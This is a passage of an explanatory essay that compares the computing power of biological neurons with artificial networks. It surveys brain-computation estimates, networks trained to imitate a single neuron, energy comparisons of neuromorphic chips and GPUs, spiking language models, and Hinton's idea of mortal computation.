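Recordings from living animals support the idea that dendrites work partly on their own. In August 2026, Scientific American reported on dendrites that preserved traces of past activity or whose activity ran ahead of the cell body's. Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz, a Cornell University neuroscientist who was not involved in the research, said that perhaps the best analogy is that "a neuron itself is already a neural network".

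Lynn's results point the other way. Lynn (2026), in *Simple Input–Output Dependencies Explain Neuronal Activity*, fitted recordings from mouse hippocampus and visual cortex, and from the whole brain of a tiny worm, with a logistic model:

probability that the neuron is active = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ + … + b)))

This is a weighted sum passed through a smooth nonlinear function, the same form as an artificial unit. It explained more than 90 per cent of the variability in neurons' activity, and five well-chosen inputs were enough for the median neuron. A simple unit can therefore predict what a neuron usually does among its neighbours. This is weaker evidence about what the cell could do, because activity in a network is correlated, so a few neurons can predict another's activity even if we don't know how that cell combines thousands of synapses.

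### Dettmers's count

In 2015 the computer scientist Tim Dettmers argued on his blog that estimates like Kurzweil's, which multiply synapses by firing rate, left out most of the brain's computing. He modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network, which slides a grid of weights called a filter over its input. The filter covered the neuron's branches and its last five time steps. A granule cell in the cerebellum, with 4 dendrites of 3 branches each, needed a filter of 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 weights. A Purkinje cell, with about 1,000 dendrites of 10 branches each, needed 50,000.

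His total for the brain was 1.075 × 10²¹ operations a second, about 100,000 times Kurzweil's working figure. He called it a lower bound because it omitted gene regulation, chains of protein signals inside the cell, the non-neuronal cells called glia, and much else that neuroscientists have linked to information processing.

The bound is less firm than it looks because its size comes largely from Dettmers's choice of convolution. He attributed almost all the brain's computation to the cerebellum, mainly to its 100 million or so Purkinje cells, which have about 100,000 synapses each. Spread over those 10¹³ synapses, his total is about 100 million operations per synapse per second, or a million per spike even if every synapse received 100 spikes a second. He noted that solving the equations for the neuron's electrical charge in simple steps takes far less computation and is accurate enough to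 reproduce real activity, but he preferred convolution because engineers know how to train it.

Dettmers also argued that because brain tissue uses so many calories, natural selection must have made it very efficient, so it was naive to expect to match the brain with much less computing. But selection favoured brains that used few calories and were made of cells, which sets no minimum on the arithmetic that a silicon machine needs. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, had made much the same comparison with birds and aircraft as Kurzweil. Dettmers granted that the comparison had some truth but asked where engineers should draw the line.

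As one example, he wrote that a person can look at an unfamiliar plant and tell how much water and sun it needs and whether it is young or old, and that deep learning would not manage this "for quite some time". Models that take images and text now answer such questions on machines that do far fewer than 10²¹ operations a second. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Dettmers argued from the "physical reality of computation" instead.

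### A network trained to predict one neuron

A more direct way to measure a neuron's complexity is to find how large a network must be to predict its output. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) did this with a detailed computer model of one large cell from a rat's cortex, with 12 types of ion channel in each piece of its dendrites. The model received random spikes equivalent to input from 8,000 excitatory synapses, each firing about once a second, and 2,000 inhibitory synapses, each firing four times a second. The researchers then trained artificial networks to predict the model's output, millisecond by millisecond, from the same input.

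The model cell fired only about once a second, so a network that never predicted a spike would be right in about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. The researchers therefore scored the network by AUC, the probability that it rates a spike as more likely in a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than in a randomly chosen millisecond without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

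| Simulated target | Network that fitted it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, 100 synapses | 1 unit | AUC 0.997 |
| One dendritic branch, 9 synapses | 4 units in one layer | 0.99 correlation with peak voltage |
| Whole cell without NMDA receptors | 128 units in one layer | AUC 0.9913 |
| Whole cell | 7 layers of 128 units | AUC 0.9911 |

The seven-layer network also reproduced 94.6 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage. The popular claim that one neuron equals about 1,000 artificial ones comes from its 896 units. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. The network's spike predictions are still imperfect, with an AUC of 0.991. To turn scores into spikes, the researchers allowed false alarms in 0.2 per cent of silent milliseconds, or about two a second, for a cell that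 fires once a second. Some of these false alarms would be real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late.

The NMDA receptor explains most of the difference between the last two rows. It is a channel that opens fully only when transmitter is present and the membrane voltage around it is already high, so a synapse's effect depends on whether its neighbours are active. It also closes slowly, over about 70 milliseconds in the model, compared with 3 for the AMPA receptor. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can therefore have a much larger effect than they would separately. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors and increased the input to keep the cell firing at the same rate, a single layer was enough. The inputs to the cell's most distant branches then had almost no influence on its spikes.

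If each neuron corresponds to five to eight layers, the brain's chain of about 100 neurons in half a second corresponds to 500 to 800 layers. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) converts in the other direction, equating a 50-layer image network with about 10 neurons. London cautioned that the number of layers does not translate simply into complexity, and that needing 1,000 units does not make a neuron 1,000 times as complex. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at University College London, noted that the experiment compares one model with another, since nobody can record the complete input and output of a real neuron. Real neurons might be more complex than the simulated one. They might also be simpler to predict, because Beniaguev and colleagues treated their network's size as an upper bound, and a better search could find a smaller network.

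### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith's 2020 report, which he wrote after consulting more than 30 experts, is the most thorough attempt to turn such evidence into a figure for the whole brain. Carlsmith used four methods:

1. The mechanistic method adds up the arithmetic needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to do what the brain does.
2. The functional method takes a region whose job machines can already do and scales up, as Moravec did with the retina.
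3. The limit method uses physics to set a ceiling. At body temperature, Landauer's limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit erased, so 20 watts pays for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do more operations than that.
4. The communication method infers computing capacity from how much information the brain moves around. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly.

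He gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which suggested that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second is enough. The simplest version of this method counts one operation for each spike that arrives at a synapse. A neuron with 5,000 synapses, each receiving a spike every two seconds, then needs 2,500 operations a second, and 100 billion such neurons need 2.5 × 10¹⁴, which two or three V100 chips can perform.

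Deciding when to fire adds to this. A leaky integrate-and-fire model that updates its voltage every millisecond, with about five operations per update, needs 5,000 operations a second, twice as many as the synapses. For the whole brain this adds 5 × 10¹⁴. The estimate then depends on a few choices:

| Assumption | Operations per second for the brain |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.1 spikes a second, 1 operation per arrival | 10¹³ |
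| 10¹⁵ synapses, 1 spike a second, 1 operation per arrival | 10¹⁵ |
| The same, with 100 operations per arrival | 10¹⁷ |
| Every synapse updated each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |

The number of synapses and the firing rate are each uncertain enough to change the estimate by a factor of 10. The computation needed each time a spike arrives at a synapse could change it by a factor of 100, and the dispute over dendrites and chemistry is about this quantity. Kurzweil's higher figure comes mostly from assuming that each connection acts 200 times a second, which would take more energy than the cortex has available.

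Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not to be enough to do tasks as well as a brain, and put the chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. His background is in philosophy, and he warned that the experts willing to talk to him may have favoured low figures. The estimate also assumes that someone has written or trained the right software, and that memory is not a bottleneck. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he could not store its 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights and had to regenerate the wiring at every step.

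### Imitating a cell and doing its job

Carlsmith's figures are estimates of how much computation is enough, not the minimum required. This matters for the Beniaguev result because imitating a cell spike by spike can take a very different amount of computation from performing the cell's role in a task.

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* that the number of adjustable weights needed to imitate a neuron depends heavily on the model's design. The seven-layer network had about 10 million weights. It has no memory, so it must reprocess a stretch of past input every millisecond. They designed a unit that stores a small set of numbers between steps. Each number fades at its own rate, much as the voltage of a membrane leaks away, and a small network updates all of them from the incoming spikes. This unit reached the same AUC of 0.991 with about 53,000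 weights. A version that first added up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as a dendritic branch does, needed about 8,000.

The table converts these sizes into speed, assuming that a network uses each weight once per simulated millisecond and that all of the brain's 100 billion neurons are as complex as this one. Most neurons are far smaller, so the figures in the right-hand column are overestimates.

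| Method | Operations per second, one neuron | Operations per second, whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| One operation per spike arrival | 10² to 10⁴ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ |
| Leaky memory unit with branches | 8 × 10⁶ | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Leaky memory unit without branches | 5 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Seven-layer network | 10¹⁰ | 10²¹ |

The last row happens to match Dettmers's total. But the three lower rows all imitate the same cell, and the computation needed fell by a factor of more than 1,000, from 10 million V100 chips to 8,000, because someone found a better way to imitate it. Much of the neuron's apparent complexity therefore came from the mismatch between the first network and the cell. Spieler and colleagues found that some of it is real, however. Their unit needed 10 to 20 fading numbers, many more than the usual simple models have, and it predicted much worse when they simplified the way it combined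 inputs.

Even the imitation that needs the least computation might do more than the cell's job requires. The input in these experiments was random, so the networks learned how the cell responds to anything, including patterns it might never meet. ELSC, the institute where Beniaguev and colleagues work, acknowledges in *In the Spotlight* that nobody yet knows which of these abilities the brain uses. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*, a forum post, suggested that some of the complexity may be unused or a fixed overhead of being a cell. He added that imitation may also be difficult in the opposite direction. One artificial unit can multiply numbers to seven decimal digits, while a firing rate carries two or three, so a brain would need many neurons to copy a single unit exactly, though nobody takes that as evidence that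 the unit is more intelligent than a neuron.

*Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, applies the same distinction to Dettmers. It argues that his analysis is much more reasonable as an estimate for whole brain emulation, which means copying an actual brain in software, than for building a machine with general intelligence.

Researchers have to test a neuron on tasks to learn what its extra machinery contributes. *What can a neuron compute*, a June 2026 preprint, does this with simulated cortical cells. Harder tasks drew on more of the dendrites' special responses, and performance dropped markedly when the researchers removed those responses or collapsed the branches. This shows, in a simulation but not in an animal, that a single cell could use its dendrites for difficult work. Spieler and colleagues tried their unit on machine-learning tasks, including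 Pathfinder-X, which asks whether a path joins two points in an image that the network reads as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels. The unit scored over 70 per cent. Guessing gives 50, and many transformers, the type of network behind language models, did no better. The unit's slowly fading memory was the useful ingredient, and other designs for long sequences now include such a memory without reference to dendrites.

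Dendrites may also branch to give each synapse a local signal for how to correct itself, which chips do not need. Wilmes, Pfister and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, argue that separate compartments provide this signal by letting a neuron hold several pieces of information at once. An artificial network needs a correction signal too, but backpropagation computes it in software and delivers it to every weight. If Wilmes and colleagues are right, a machine has to do what dendrites do for learning, but it can already do so without copying them.

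Segev drew the opposite lesson from his team's result in 2021 and called for AI engineers to replace each simple unit with a small deep network that behaves like a neuron. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, said it was an open question whether this would bring any computational advantage. An ordinary network can already learn to use a group of its units that way where it helps, so any benefit would have to come from building the group in beforehand. Smaller projects have tried this. For example, *Memory-DD* (2025) describes a unit that predicts sequences efficiently by multiplying signals together, as one dendritic branch can gate another. Segev's group has since studied human neurons. Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell* (July 2026) still described AI built from such units as something the research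 might inspire, and called the units in today's leading systems highly simplified.

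## 2014 to 2026: chips that copy neurons, and how they compare

The experiments with simulated dendrites ran as software on ordinary processors. Engineers have also built neurons directly into silicon, as Mead had proposed to save energy. Since 2014, some of their chips have been large enough to compare with those that run mainstream AI.

### Five chips and what each copies

IBM unveiled TrueNorth in 2014, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. TrueNorth copies the spike and, like the brain, stores the strength of each connection where it is used. According to The Next Platform, a website about large computers, the chip has 4,096 cores, each of which links 256 incoming axons to 256 neurons through a grid. Every crossing in the grid is a possible synapse, which makes 65,536 per core and about 268 million on the chip. When a spike arrives on an axon, the core adds to the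 stored voltage of each neuron that the axon reaches, so a core that receives no spikes does little work.

Intel's Loihi 2 (2021) is more flexible. According to *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025), it has 120 cores, and its "spikes" can carry a number of up to 32 bits, whereas a biological spike is all or nothing. Each simulated neuron runs a short program, so engineers can choose how much of a real neuron's behavior to copy.

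SpiNNaker 2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, contains many small general-purpose processors that simulate neurons in software. It copies the brain's pattern of communication, in which huge numbers of units exchange very short messages. BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, copies the most of the biology. Its 512 neurons are analogue circuits in which a voltage builds up and leaks away as it does across a neuron's membrane, but the spikes between them travel as digital messages.

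IBM's NorthPole (2023) copies the least. It has no spikes or membranes and multiplies tables of numbers as ordinary AI chips do, but it follows the brain in placing memory alongside its processing cores. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip of 256 cores with 224 megabytes of memory spread among and beside them. All of a network's weights stay on the chip while the network runs.

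The table's NorthPole figures come from DeBole and colleagues. The rest come from *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026). The last column is power divided by operations per second.

| Chip | What it copies | Area (mm²) | Power (watts) | Operations per second | Picojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | spikes, local memory | 430 | 0.065 | 26 billion | 2.5 |
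| Loihi 2 | messages sent only when needed, local memory | 31 | 2.26 | 33.9 trillion | 0.07 |
| SpiNNaker 2 | short messages among many units | 8.76 | 0.72 | 4.6 trillion | 0.16 |
| BrainScaleS-2 | membrane voltage, spikes | 32 | 5.6 | 52 billion | 108 |
| NorthPole | local memory | 800 | under 55 | 208 trillion | about 0.26 |
| Nvidia H100, an ordinary AI chip | nothing | 814 | 700 | 3,958 trillion | 0.18 |

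Some of these figures are less comparable than they look. The area for SpiNNaker 2 probably belongs to a small test chip, and the power for BrainScaleS-2 may include the electronics around the chip. Loihi 2's 2.26 watts is the maximum power of Hala Point, a 2,600-watt box of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, divided by the number of chips. Intel says Hala Point handles more than 380 trillion 8-bit synaptic operations a second. At maximum power, that comes to 6.8 picojoules each, about 100 times the figure in the table. The table's figure probably counts multiplications the chip skips because a number is zero. Nvidia's rate for the H100 also assumes that half the weights are zero. Without that assumption, the H100's figure is about 0.35 picojoules per operation.

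These figures don't show that chips use less energy when they copy more of the neuron. BrainScaleS-2 copies the most and uses the most energy per operation, although its transistors are also several generations older than the H100's. TrueNorth's 2.5 picojoules is slightly above Carlsmith's range for a biological synapse, 0.02 to 2 picojoules, but the brain has far more synapses. Hala Point has 128 billion, so matching the low estimate of 10¹⁴ in a human brain would take about 780 Hala Points, drawing some 2 megawatts at full power.

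NorthPole is the only one of the five with published results on language models with billions of weights. DeBole and colleagues report that 16 NorthPole cards ran a model with 3 billion weights at 28,356 tokens a second (tokens are the words and parts of words a language model reads and writes). The cards drew 672 watts, or 24 millijoules per token. A full rack of 288 cards can run three copies of an 8-billion-weight model, each serving 28 people at 2.8 milliseconds per token. That is about 30,000 tokens a second on 30 kilowatts, or 1 joule per token. The rack uses more energy per token partly because the model is larger and partly because its figure includes the host computers, which the smaller test left out.

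Few of these designs have direct successors. IBM has retired TrueNorth, and the same group's next chip, NorthPole, does not use spikes. Science News' *More brainlike computers could change AI for the better* (2025) reported that the academic teams behind BrainScaleS-2 had no plans to scale it up. Developing a new chip is expensive and risky. Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's project for 22 years, writes that an error in a finished design means losing "a year and the budget" (Modha (2026), in *False Positives and False Negatives*). In August 2026 he announced that he had founded a company, but did not say what it would make.

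### A copied neuron can run a thousand times faster

BrainScaleS offers the clearest evidence on speed, because it copies how a neuron's voltage changes over time but not how long the change takes. A neuron's membrane charges slowly because its capacitance is large and its currents are small. The rat neuron in Howarth and colleagues' energy budget has a capacitance of about 460 picofarads, so a current of 1 nanoampere takes about 11 milliseconds to raise its voltage by 25 millivolts, roughly the distance to the threshold. A current of 50 nanoamperes raises the voltage of a 1-picofarad circuit by half a volt in 10 microseconds.

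*Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) also attributes the speed of the BrainScaleS chips to their large currents and small capacitors. The first generation put about 200,000 neurons on a silicon wafer and ran 10,000 times faster than biology. BrainScaleS-2 runs 1,000 times faster than biology, according to *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022). At that rate, it simulates a day of neural activity in about 86 seconds, so researchers can study slow processes such as learning more quickly.

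Using a neuron's equation therefore does not make a chip slow. TrueNorth and the first Loihi run at the brain's pace, according to *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020). Their designers could have made them faster, but a chip that processes live camera input gains little from finishing a millisecond's work in a microsecond. The circuits in BrainScaleS, by contrast, can't slow down enough to respond to the outside world in real time.

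Running faster also means sending more messages per second. A neuron that fires 10 times a second in a brain fires 10,000 times a second on BrainScaleS-2. The chip can handle the traffic from its 512 neurons, but 100 billion neurons that each fired once a second in the brain would produce 10¹⁴ spikes a second at that speed, and most would have to travel between chips.

*Neuromorphic computing* (Dickman, 2025), an article in Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine, describes a machine designed by the laboratory's researchers and their collaborators. It would have as many neurons as the human cortex and fit in a box of two square metres. The researchers calculate that it could run 250,000 to 1,000,000 times faster than a brain on 10 kilowatts, but nobody has built it. By Lennie's figures, the human cortex performs about 5 × 10¹³ synaptic operations a second, so the machine would have to use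 between 0.2 and 0.8 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per operation. That is 200 to 850 times less than the cortex uses and at least 3,000 times less than TrueNorth uses.

Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* that one of today's best transistors uses 0.03 to 0.05 femtojoules each time it switches. For each synaptic operation, including its share of moving the spike, the Los Alamos machine could use the energy of perhaps 5 to 25 such switches, so it would need devices quite unlike those in the five chips above.

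### How much energy a spike saves

A spike is always 1, so a spiking chip can add the connection's weight without the multiplication that an ordinary unit needs for each input. If three connections have weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.7 and spikes arrive on the first and last, the chip does two additions and gets 1.2. But a spiking neuron may need several spikes to convey what an ordinary unit conveys in one number, and each spike requires another addition.

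Let s be the average number of spikes that cross each connection while a network processes one input. The spiking network uses less energy if:

s < (E_MA + E_read) / (E_add + E_read)

E_MA is the energy for a multiplication and an addition, E_add for an addition alone, and E_read for fetching the weight from memory.

Most comparisons use energy measurements that the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz published in 2014 for chips with 45-nanometre transistors. *STEP* (2025), a platform for testing spiking transformers, gives 4.6 picojoules for a 32-bit multiplication plus an addition, and 0.9 for the addition alone. Fetching 32 bits from a small memory next to the circuit takes about 5 picojoules, but *STEP* assumes a 16-megabyte memory, which takes about 100 (3.12 per bit). With 8-bit whole numbers, a multiplication takes about 0.2 picojoules, an addition 0.03, and a read from the small memory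 about 1.25.

| Numbers and memory | Ordinary network, per connection | Spiking network, per spike | Spiking uses less if s is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, arithmetic only | 4.6 pJ | 0.9 pJ | 5.1 |
| 32-bit, small memory | 9.6 pJ | 5.9 pJ | 1.6 |
| 32-bit, 16-megabyte memory | 104 pJ | 101 pJ | 1.04 |
| 8-bit, arithmetic only | 0.23 pJ | 0.03 pJ | 7.7 |
| 8-bit, small memory | 1.48 pJ | 1.28 pJ | 1.2 |

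If only arithmetic is counted, a spiking network uses less energy than a conventional one until it reaches five to eight spikes per connection. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) cites a more conservative estimate that three additions use as much energy as one multiplication and addition, which lowers the limit to three spikes. Most of the advantage disappears once fetching the weights is included, because both networks have to fetch them. The larger the memory, the closer the limit gets to one spike.

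Even this comparison may favor spiking networks too much. A spiking neuron's voltage must be stored between spikes, so in the energy model of *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency* (2022), each arriving spike makes the chip look up the voltage of every neuron it affects as well as the weights. If each spike takes three accesses to the small memory, to read the weight, read the voltage and write the updated voltage, it uses 15.9 picojoules. An ordinary unit that reads its weight and input but keeps its running sum inside the arithmetic circuit uses 14.6, so the spiking network uses more energy even at one spike per connection. Energy use also depends on how the network reuses data. *Sustainable AI* (2025) notes that networks for images apply the same weights at many positions, which reduces reads from distant memory.

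Numerical precision can affect energy use more than spikes do. By the table's figures, a spiking network with 32-bit weights uses less energy than an ordinary 8-bit network only if there is fewer than one spike per four connections. *HYPER-SNN* (2021) found that reducing an ordinary network's numbers from 32 bits to 6 cut its arithmetic energy by a factor of 12.5. Anyone who compares a low-precision spiking network with a 32-bit ordinary one therefore credits spikes with a saving that lower precision would also give the ordinary network.

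*SpikeQ* (2026) describes a spiking network that classified small photographs and, with 32-bit weights, spent 79 per cent of its estimated energy on memory. Shrinking the weights to 4 bits cut the total to less than a sixth, while memory's share rose to 91 per cent. The neurons still fired about 20 per cent of the time, so the saving did not come from fewer spikes.

### Comparisons with equally capable networks

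A fair test also has to match what the two networks can express. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024) did this in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* by counting the different messages a neuron can send. A neuron can fire from 0 to T times in T time steps, so it can send T + 1 different messages. An ordinary number needs log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up, to represent as many. A spiking network that runs for 15 steps therefore matches an ordinary one with 4-bit numbers. If its neurons fire on a fifth of the steps, 3 spikes cross each connection, which is too many to save energy once the energy used by memory is included. Yan and colleagues included the energy used to move data across the chip and found that spiking networks use less energy under some conditions, which depend on the number of steps, how often neurons fire, the size of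 the model and the design of the memory.

*STEP* compared a spiking transformer with an ordinary transformer that used low-precision numbers. The spiking version used slightly less energy for arithmetic but more in total, including memory, because it has to keep updating its neurons' voltages.

Measurements on real chips have often favoured neuromorphic hardware by much more than these models suggest. *Modern Neuromorphic AI* (Simeone, 2026) lists comparisons, at about equal accuracy, between ordinary networks on graphics processors and spiking networks on Intel's Loihi chips. Loihi used 109 times less energy to spot keywords in speech and 100 times less to classify small images, but only 2 times less to divide an image into its parts. Science News describes a video task on which Loihi 2 used 150 times less energy than a graphics processor.

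Much of this difference comes from the type of task. In video and sound, most of the signal stays the same from one moment to the next. An ordinary network recomputes every frame, while the network on Loihi 2 keeps its earlier results and processes only the changes. A graphics processor is also inefficient when it runs one small task at a time, because most of its circuits sit idle while still using power. The results are therefore good evidence for using neuromorphic chips in hearing aids, drones and cameras, but weaker evidence for using them in data centres, where ordinary chips serve many users at once.

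The choice of comparison can also inflate a ratio. Mihai Petrovici, a neuromorphic researcher at the University of Bern, trained a spiking network to play the video game Pong on BrainScaleS-2, which used a thousandth of the energy of a simulation of the same network on a general-purpose processor. That shows how much energy it takes to simulate spiking neurons on a processor poorly suited to the task. A comparison with an ordinary network on a graphics processor tests the value of copying neurons more directly. In that comparison, training BrainScaleS-2 to recognise handwriting took about a hundredth of the energy.

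### Language models on neuromorphic chips

Language models are a harder test, since they have far more weights and were designed around graphics processors. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a model with 370 million weights, each limited to −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale, so that the chip can add or subtract instead of multiplying. Its layers carry a memory from token to token without going back over the whole text. They compared it with a transformer of similar size on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices.

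| | Tokens per second | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted model on Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 405 millijoules |
| Transformer with 400 million weights on Jetson | 13 to 15 | 720 to 1,200 millijoules |
| Adapted model on an H100, one user at a time | about 13 | about 10,000 millijoules |

These Loihi 2 figures are estimates from a preliminary version that placed one block of the model on a chip. The adapted model also averaged 39.6 per cent over six language tests, compared with 51.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-500M, a somewhat larger transformer that used at least 785 millijoules per token on the Jetson. Part of the energy saving therefore reflects a less capable model.

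The energy efficiency of an ordinary chip like the H100 depends heavily on keeping it busy. When the H100 produced one token at a time for one user, it used about 25 times as much energy as Loihi 2. When it read a prompt of 16,000 tokens, which it can process in parallel, it used 0.9 millijoules per token, compared with 3.7 for Loihi 2.

Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, then made the same model quieter. They put a gate before each set of weights:

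output = sign(x) · max(0, |x| − Δ)

The model learns the threshold Δ during training. If Δ is 0.5, an input of 0.3 becomes 0, an input of 0.8 becomes 0.3 and an input of −1.2 becomes −0.7. Whenever the output is 0, the chip can skip every weight that would multiply it. This removed up to 76 per cent of the multiplications and additions with little loss of quality. Richter and colleagues project from earlier measurements of the model on Loihi 2 that the chip would produce text up to 5.4 times faster and use up to 5.4 times less energy per token, but nobody has yet measured these gains.

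Graphics processors gain much less from such gaps, because they read memory in long continuous stretches and their circuits work in lockstep. Skipping a scattered 76 per cent of the numbers leaves many circuits waiting for the others to finish. The neuromorphic design handles these gaps better than ordinary AI chips do. But the units in this model send graded numbers, as Loihi 2 allows, and some of those numbers are negative, which spikes cannot be. The useful idea was to skip unneeded messages, rather than to copy the spikes themselves.

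Other researchers have built language models that do use all-or-nothing spikes. Simeone reports one based on RWKV, a design that also carries a memory from token to token, that uses an estimated 32 times less energy than its conventional counterpart. Another, based on self-attention, the mechanism in transformers, uses an estimated half as much energy as its counterpart. Both estimates come from counting operations, which was unreliable in the comparisons above when it left out memory.

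### What ordinary AI has taken up

Mainstream engineers have meanwhile adopted some of the same ways of reducing computation on ordinary chips. Leading language models can now run with signals of only 4 bits between their units, which Simeone sees as a move towards the single bit of a spike. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, describe methods that shrink weights to 3 or 4 bits with little loss of accuracy, and hardware that skips two weights in each group of four.

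Many large models also use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's parts, called experts. Mixtral, for example, stores 46.7 billion weights and uses 12.9 billion of them, about 28 per cent, for each token. Most of the brain's neurons are also quiet at any moment, but the savings are different. An unused expert requires no arithmetic, but the machine still has to hold its weights in fast memory in case the next token needs them.

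Ordinary chips have also moved closer to NorthPole's arrangement of memory. Fetching numbers from a separate memory chip takes far more energy than calculating with them, so Groq and Cerebras sell AI chips that keep weights in on-chip memory. Patel and Singh still judge that neuromorphic chips are not ready for production use at the scale of the largest models, and estimate that graphics processors account for about 80 per cent of revenue from AI accelerators.

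This convergence doesn't show that engineers learned these methods from the brain, because energy use and the cost of memory give any designer a reason to send fewer, smaller numbers over shorter distances.

### Whether to copy the neuron or its principles

Advocates of neuromorphic hardware argue that the field needs larger machines before anyone can judge it. In *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Nature, 2025), Dhireesha Kudithipudi and colleagues say the field is at a critical juncture and set out the features that large systems will need, mainly for uses where size, weight and power are limited. Intel's Hala Point, the largest such system at its launch in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons, about as many as an owl.

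Katti and colleagues argue that software holds these machines back more than circuits do. Spiking networks are hard to train because a spike either happens or doesn't, while backpropagation needs gradual changes. Most neuromorphic chips therefore run networks trained on graphics processors. But Katti and colleagues also expect the energy use of ordinary digital chips to stop falling at around 0.1 picojoules per operation. They want to replace separate memory with devices that store each weight as an electrical conductance.

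Such a device multiplies by Ohm's law. An input voltage V across a conductance G produces a current G · V. Currents that meet in a wire add up, so a grid of these devices calculates a whole layer of weighted sums in one step without fetching any weights. IBM's research chip HERMES works this way, using a material that changes conductance when heated. It performs up to 63 trillion low-precision operations a second on 6.5 watts, or about 0.1 picojoules per operation. The conductances vary from device to device, and the chip has to convert its analogue results back into digital numbers.

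Mamaluy and colleagues, most of whom work at Sandia National Laboratories, agree that new devices are needed, but not that they must copy neurons. Digital neuromorphic chips use the same kind of transistor as other digital chips, so they face the same physical limits, and any advantage has to come from skipping work or moving less data. A digital multiplication and addition still involves thousands of switching events, the waste Mead complained of in 1990. Mamaluy and colleagues want circuits that do the same calculation with a handful of charge transfers, whether or not the design is modelled on biology.

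Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *The hardware is the software*, recommend deciding what to copy from brains by looking for principles that hold for any hardware. Brains are shaped by the physics of ions and membranes, and silicon has different physics. To illustrate the problem, they imagine deep-sea creatures on another planet that evolved to communicate by laser light. These creatures could easily send signals over long distances, so their brains would not need to limit long connections as ours do. An engineer who copied one of their brains in nerve tissue would copy the wrong things.

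By this test, the silicon retina was a good translation, because a transistor naturally responds to light in the logarithmic way that the eye does. Forcing transistors to reproduce an idealised mathematical neuron was a poor one, because silicon needs complicated circuits to do what a membrane does easily. Lavdevant and colleagues also criticise forcing transistors to perform ideal multiplications, so ordinary digital chips fail the test too. But there is no agreed list of principles that hold for any hardware, and they end by asking neuroscientists to supply one.

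### Hinton on knowledge that dies with its device

No two analogue chips are exactly alike, so weights that work on one may not work on another. Digital chips, including Loihi 2 and TrueNorth, avoid this problem. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) dealt with the variation between analogue chips by training a network on the BrainScaleS wafer itself and adjusting the weights to suit how its circuits behaved.

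In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton described a choice between two kinds of computer. Digital computers separate software from hardware, so the same program gives the same result on any machine. This requires transistors that behave almost identically and enough power to produce clean 0s and 1s. A network that learned on its own imprecise hardware would need neither. It could use conductances as weights and exploit the quirks of its circuits, but nobody could copy its knowledge out, and that knowledge would be lost when the device failed. Hinton called this "mortal computation" and thought it might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

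By May 2023, when he left Google, he had come to think that digital intelligence might be better. Thousands of identical copies of a digital network can each learn from different material and pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. People and mortal computers can't do this because their connections don't match from one to another, so one has to teach another by example.

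If copies of a network with a trillion weights exchange one byte per weight, they transfer 8 trillion bits. At about 40 bits a second, a rough estimate for human speech, saying that much aloud would take more than 6,000 years. Much of the exchange would be redundant, but it would still be far faster than speech. Hinton had assumed for decades that making networks more like the brain would make them better. He now thought that backpropagation on digital machines might be a better learning method than the brain's, since language models with far fewer connections than a brain know much more than any one person.

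His argument concerns learning and sharing knowledge, so it does not refute the case that analogue hardware saves energy. A hearing aid that learns its owner's voice does not need to share what it has learned with other hearing aids. For a large language model, which a company trains once and then copies to thousands of machines, being able to copy weights exactly probably justifies using a lot of electricity.

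### Living neurons as hardware

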